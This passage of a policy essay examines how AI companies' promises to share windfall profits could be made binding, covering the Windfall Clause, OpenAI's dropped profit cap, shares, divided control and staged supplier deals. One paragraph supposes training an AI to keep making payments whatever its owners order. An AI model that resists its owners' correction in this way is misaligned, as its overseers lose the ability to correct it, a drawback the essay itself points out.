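A pledge to share enormous profits has a low expected cost when a company is unlikely to earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year under the pledge. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, discounting future payments at 10% a year. Their assumptions in fact give about $1.1 billion, but either sum is small for a large company.

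If the same company had an even chance of success and payments would start in five years, the expected cost would rise to about $1.7 trillion, and no board would agree to that lightly. Once the profits arrived, the company could save $488 billion a year by refusing to pay. If by then it no longer needed outside suppliers, customers or perhaps courts, they might have no way to punish it.

OpenAI has already revised one such promise. From 2019 it limited investors' returns to 100 times what they put in and promised anything above that to its nonprofit. It dropped the limit in the 2025 reorganisation, which made it easier to raise money.

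Whether this change hurt the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under the 100-fold limit, and could therefore receive at most $1 trillion. If the company eventually pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the old rule and $130 billion with its new 26% stake. If it pays out $100 trillion, the nonprofit gets $99 trillion under the old rule and $26 trillion with the stake. The change therefore leaves the nonprofit much poorer if payouts are as large as this scenario implies, although it gains if they are more ordinary.

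OpenAI altered its plans for the change as a result of nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI still needed legal approval, which a project more powerful than its government might not need.

### What might make a promise hold

Outsiders could ask for shares now instead of a promise of money later. At recent valuations, 1% of Anthropic costs about $15 billion and 1% of OpenAI about $8.5 billion. A government that can't tell which laboratory will take the lead could buy 1% of each for less than many weapons programmes cost. Once one laboratory had won, its shares would be far more expensive, if they were for sale at all.

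Shares give their owners a claim on the gains that doesn't depend on anyone's generosity, but courts have to enforce it. If outsiders own 20 of a company's 100 shares and the board issues 400 new ones to insiders for almost nothing, the outsiders' stake falls to 4%. The board could also move the best machines to another company that the insiders own. Judges stop such moves today. Spreading shares widely would at least give many people, including some inside the project, a reason to object.

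Dividing control would make it harder for a few people to cancel an arrangement to share the project's gains. Anthropic's trust divides control to a degree, since its trustees gain nothing from higher profits. But they choose their own successors, and outsiders have no say. A board's power also depends on staff carrying out its decisions. If AI ran the company, whoever instructed the AI could ignore the board. Dividing control effectively might require several bodies, perhaps in different countries, to each hold one of the keys needed to run the project's computers.

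Outsiders will have the most leverage while the project still needs their machine tools and land, and they should probably use it to get things the project can't take back. A supplier could deliver parts in ten lots and demand a tenth of the agreed robots or shares after each one, so it would never risk going unpaid for more than one lot. AMD, which makes AI chips, has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. It agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, although it paid half of the money early.

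This leverage would disappear once the project could supply itself. Trammell and Patel point out that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, and they imagine ordinary people keeping just enough of that ability to demand a say in how society divides its resources. They don't explain how to give billions of people that much destructive power and no more, when only a few people misusing it could cause a catastrophe.

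A project that wanted others to trust it could try to bind itself. It might build factories in other countries and hand over the controls, or train its AI to make the payments whatever its owners later ordered. Outsiders could easily inspect the factories, but nobody can yet show them convincingly what an advanced model will do years later. The AI would also have to resist its owners on the payments while obeying them on other matters, which would make it harder to correct if something went wrong.

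Robots and factories that outsiders already control seem the safest of these remedies, followed by shares that many people own. A promise alone is the weakest. None would help much against a project willing and able to take everything by force.

### Objections to sharing

Commitments to share gains haven't deterred investors much so far, though investors might refuse to fund a project that had to give its gains away. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the public a month after announcing its 5% fund, and investors backed OpenAI for years under the 100-fold limit. But OpenAI removed that limit when it needed much more money. The Windfall Clause never takes more than half of an extra dollar of profit, so a company always gains by earning more.

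Incentives might matter less once machines do all the work. Trammell and Patel argue that society will then no longer have to reward hard work, although a tax on capital would still discourage saving. In their simplest model, a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds divided equally, wouldn't discourage saving. But it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

Sharing could also give more people access to dangerous technology, since an AI that designs medicines might design biological weapons. This is a good reason to be careful about giving away the AI itself, but a weak reason to withhold money, finished drugs or shares. Outsiders who receive only finished products, however, stay dependent on the project. How much risk to accept for independence is a political question, and the project has an interest in exaggerating the risk.

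The objection to sharing that seems hardest to answer is that it would entrench the project. People who lived on the project's dividends would hesitate to vote for breaking it up. A government that owned 20% of the project would lose $20 billion from any rule that cut the project's profits by $100 billion. Charitable giving can also buy goodwill. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but in 2026 it separately gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

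Some designs reduce this danger. A fund could hold shares in every AI company, so that its returns didn't depend on which one won, and a separate regulator could set the rules. A fixed formula for payments would stop the project from rewarding its friends and punishing its critics. Refusing the project's money wouldn't necessarily weaken it. If the project could already supply itself, it would be just as powerful without making the payments, and outsiders would be poorer.
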